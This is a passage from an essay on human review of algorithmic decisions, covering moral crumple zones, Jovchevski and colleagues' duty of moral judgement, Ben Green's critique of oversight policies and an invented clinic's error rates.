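A human reviewer gives people someone to blame, but she may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors she could not have prevented. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns organisations against using overseers as scapegoats and recommends asking why the system and its procedures allowed the error.

Accountability doesn't require a reviewer either, since a hospital can answer for the error rate it accepted. The hospital may be able to justify that choice better than a physician could justify one approval among hundreds.

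Jovchevski and colleagues give a reason for human review that does not depend on accuracy. They start from the objection that letting an autonomous weapon decide whom to kill disregards those people's dignity, because a machine can't appreciate the worth of a human life. They extend this to other decisions with grave consequences. In their view, the person in the loop has a duty to exercise moral judgement and to justify the decision with reasons that bear on the particular case. An operator who says "I thought the output was wrong, but the system is usually reliable" has not met this duty. They suggest that an error made by deferring in this way is morally more troubling than the same error made by a machine with full authority.

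The argument explains why many people would object to a machine that sentences criminals, however accurate it was. It also does not support rubber-stamping, because a person who approves everything exercises no judgement.

The duty's requirements are less clear when the machine is better than the person reviewing it. The physician in the invented clinic could tell her patient that people with his combination of results have an 18% chance of being ill, and that missing the disease would be far worse than a needless biopsy. Her reasoning depends on the machine's reliability, but it also considers him and his interests. Jovchevski and colleagues allow an operator to follow the machine after critical reflection, so she seems to meet the duty. But her answer differs only slightly from the unacceptable one, and a tired physician could learn to recite it without thinking it through.

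If human judgement makes the decision less accurate, the duty also disadvantages the people it is supposed to respect. A patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate machine. Since the physician owes the duty to him, it seems he should be able to waive it, and the GDPR's exception for consent works in a similar way. A defendant awaiting sentence or a person the military has marked as a target has no such choice, so the argument is stronger in their cases than in a clinic.

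### Whether review makes flawed systems acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. People mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies call for. But the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. Responsibility then shifts from those who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

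The EDPS gives a related example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

It is hard to test whether oversight rules lead to worse systems, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have adopted without them. Some might have used the same ones with no reviewer. The evidence from Pennsylvania also shows that staff can catch some faults that nobody had planned for. But the table above gives Green's argument some support. Review does the most good when the machine is poor, so it can make a poor machine look tolerable. A system that is wrong 10% of the time is still wrong 6.8% of the time after that fairly capable reviewer has checked it, and a better system with no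 reviewer might do less harm.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run the tests, rather than on an applicant who has only one refusal letter. Green does not propose to remove people from decisions.

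The delay would cause harm if the algorithm is better than what people do now. In the invented clinic, physicians would screen patients without the algorithm while the clinic gathered evidence about oversight. Every 1,000 patients screened this way would suffer 90 more units of harm in total than if the algorithm decided alone.
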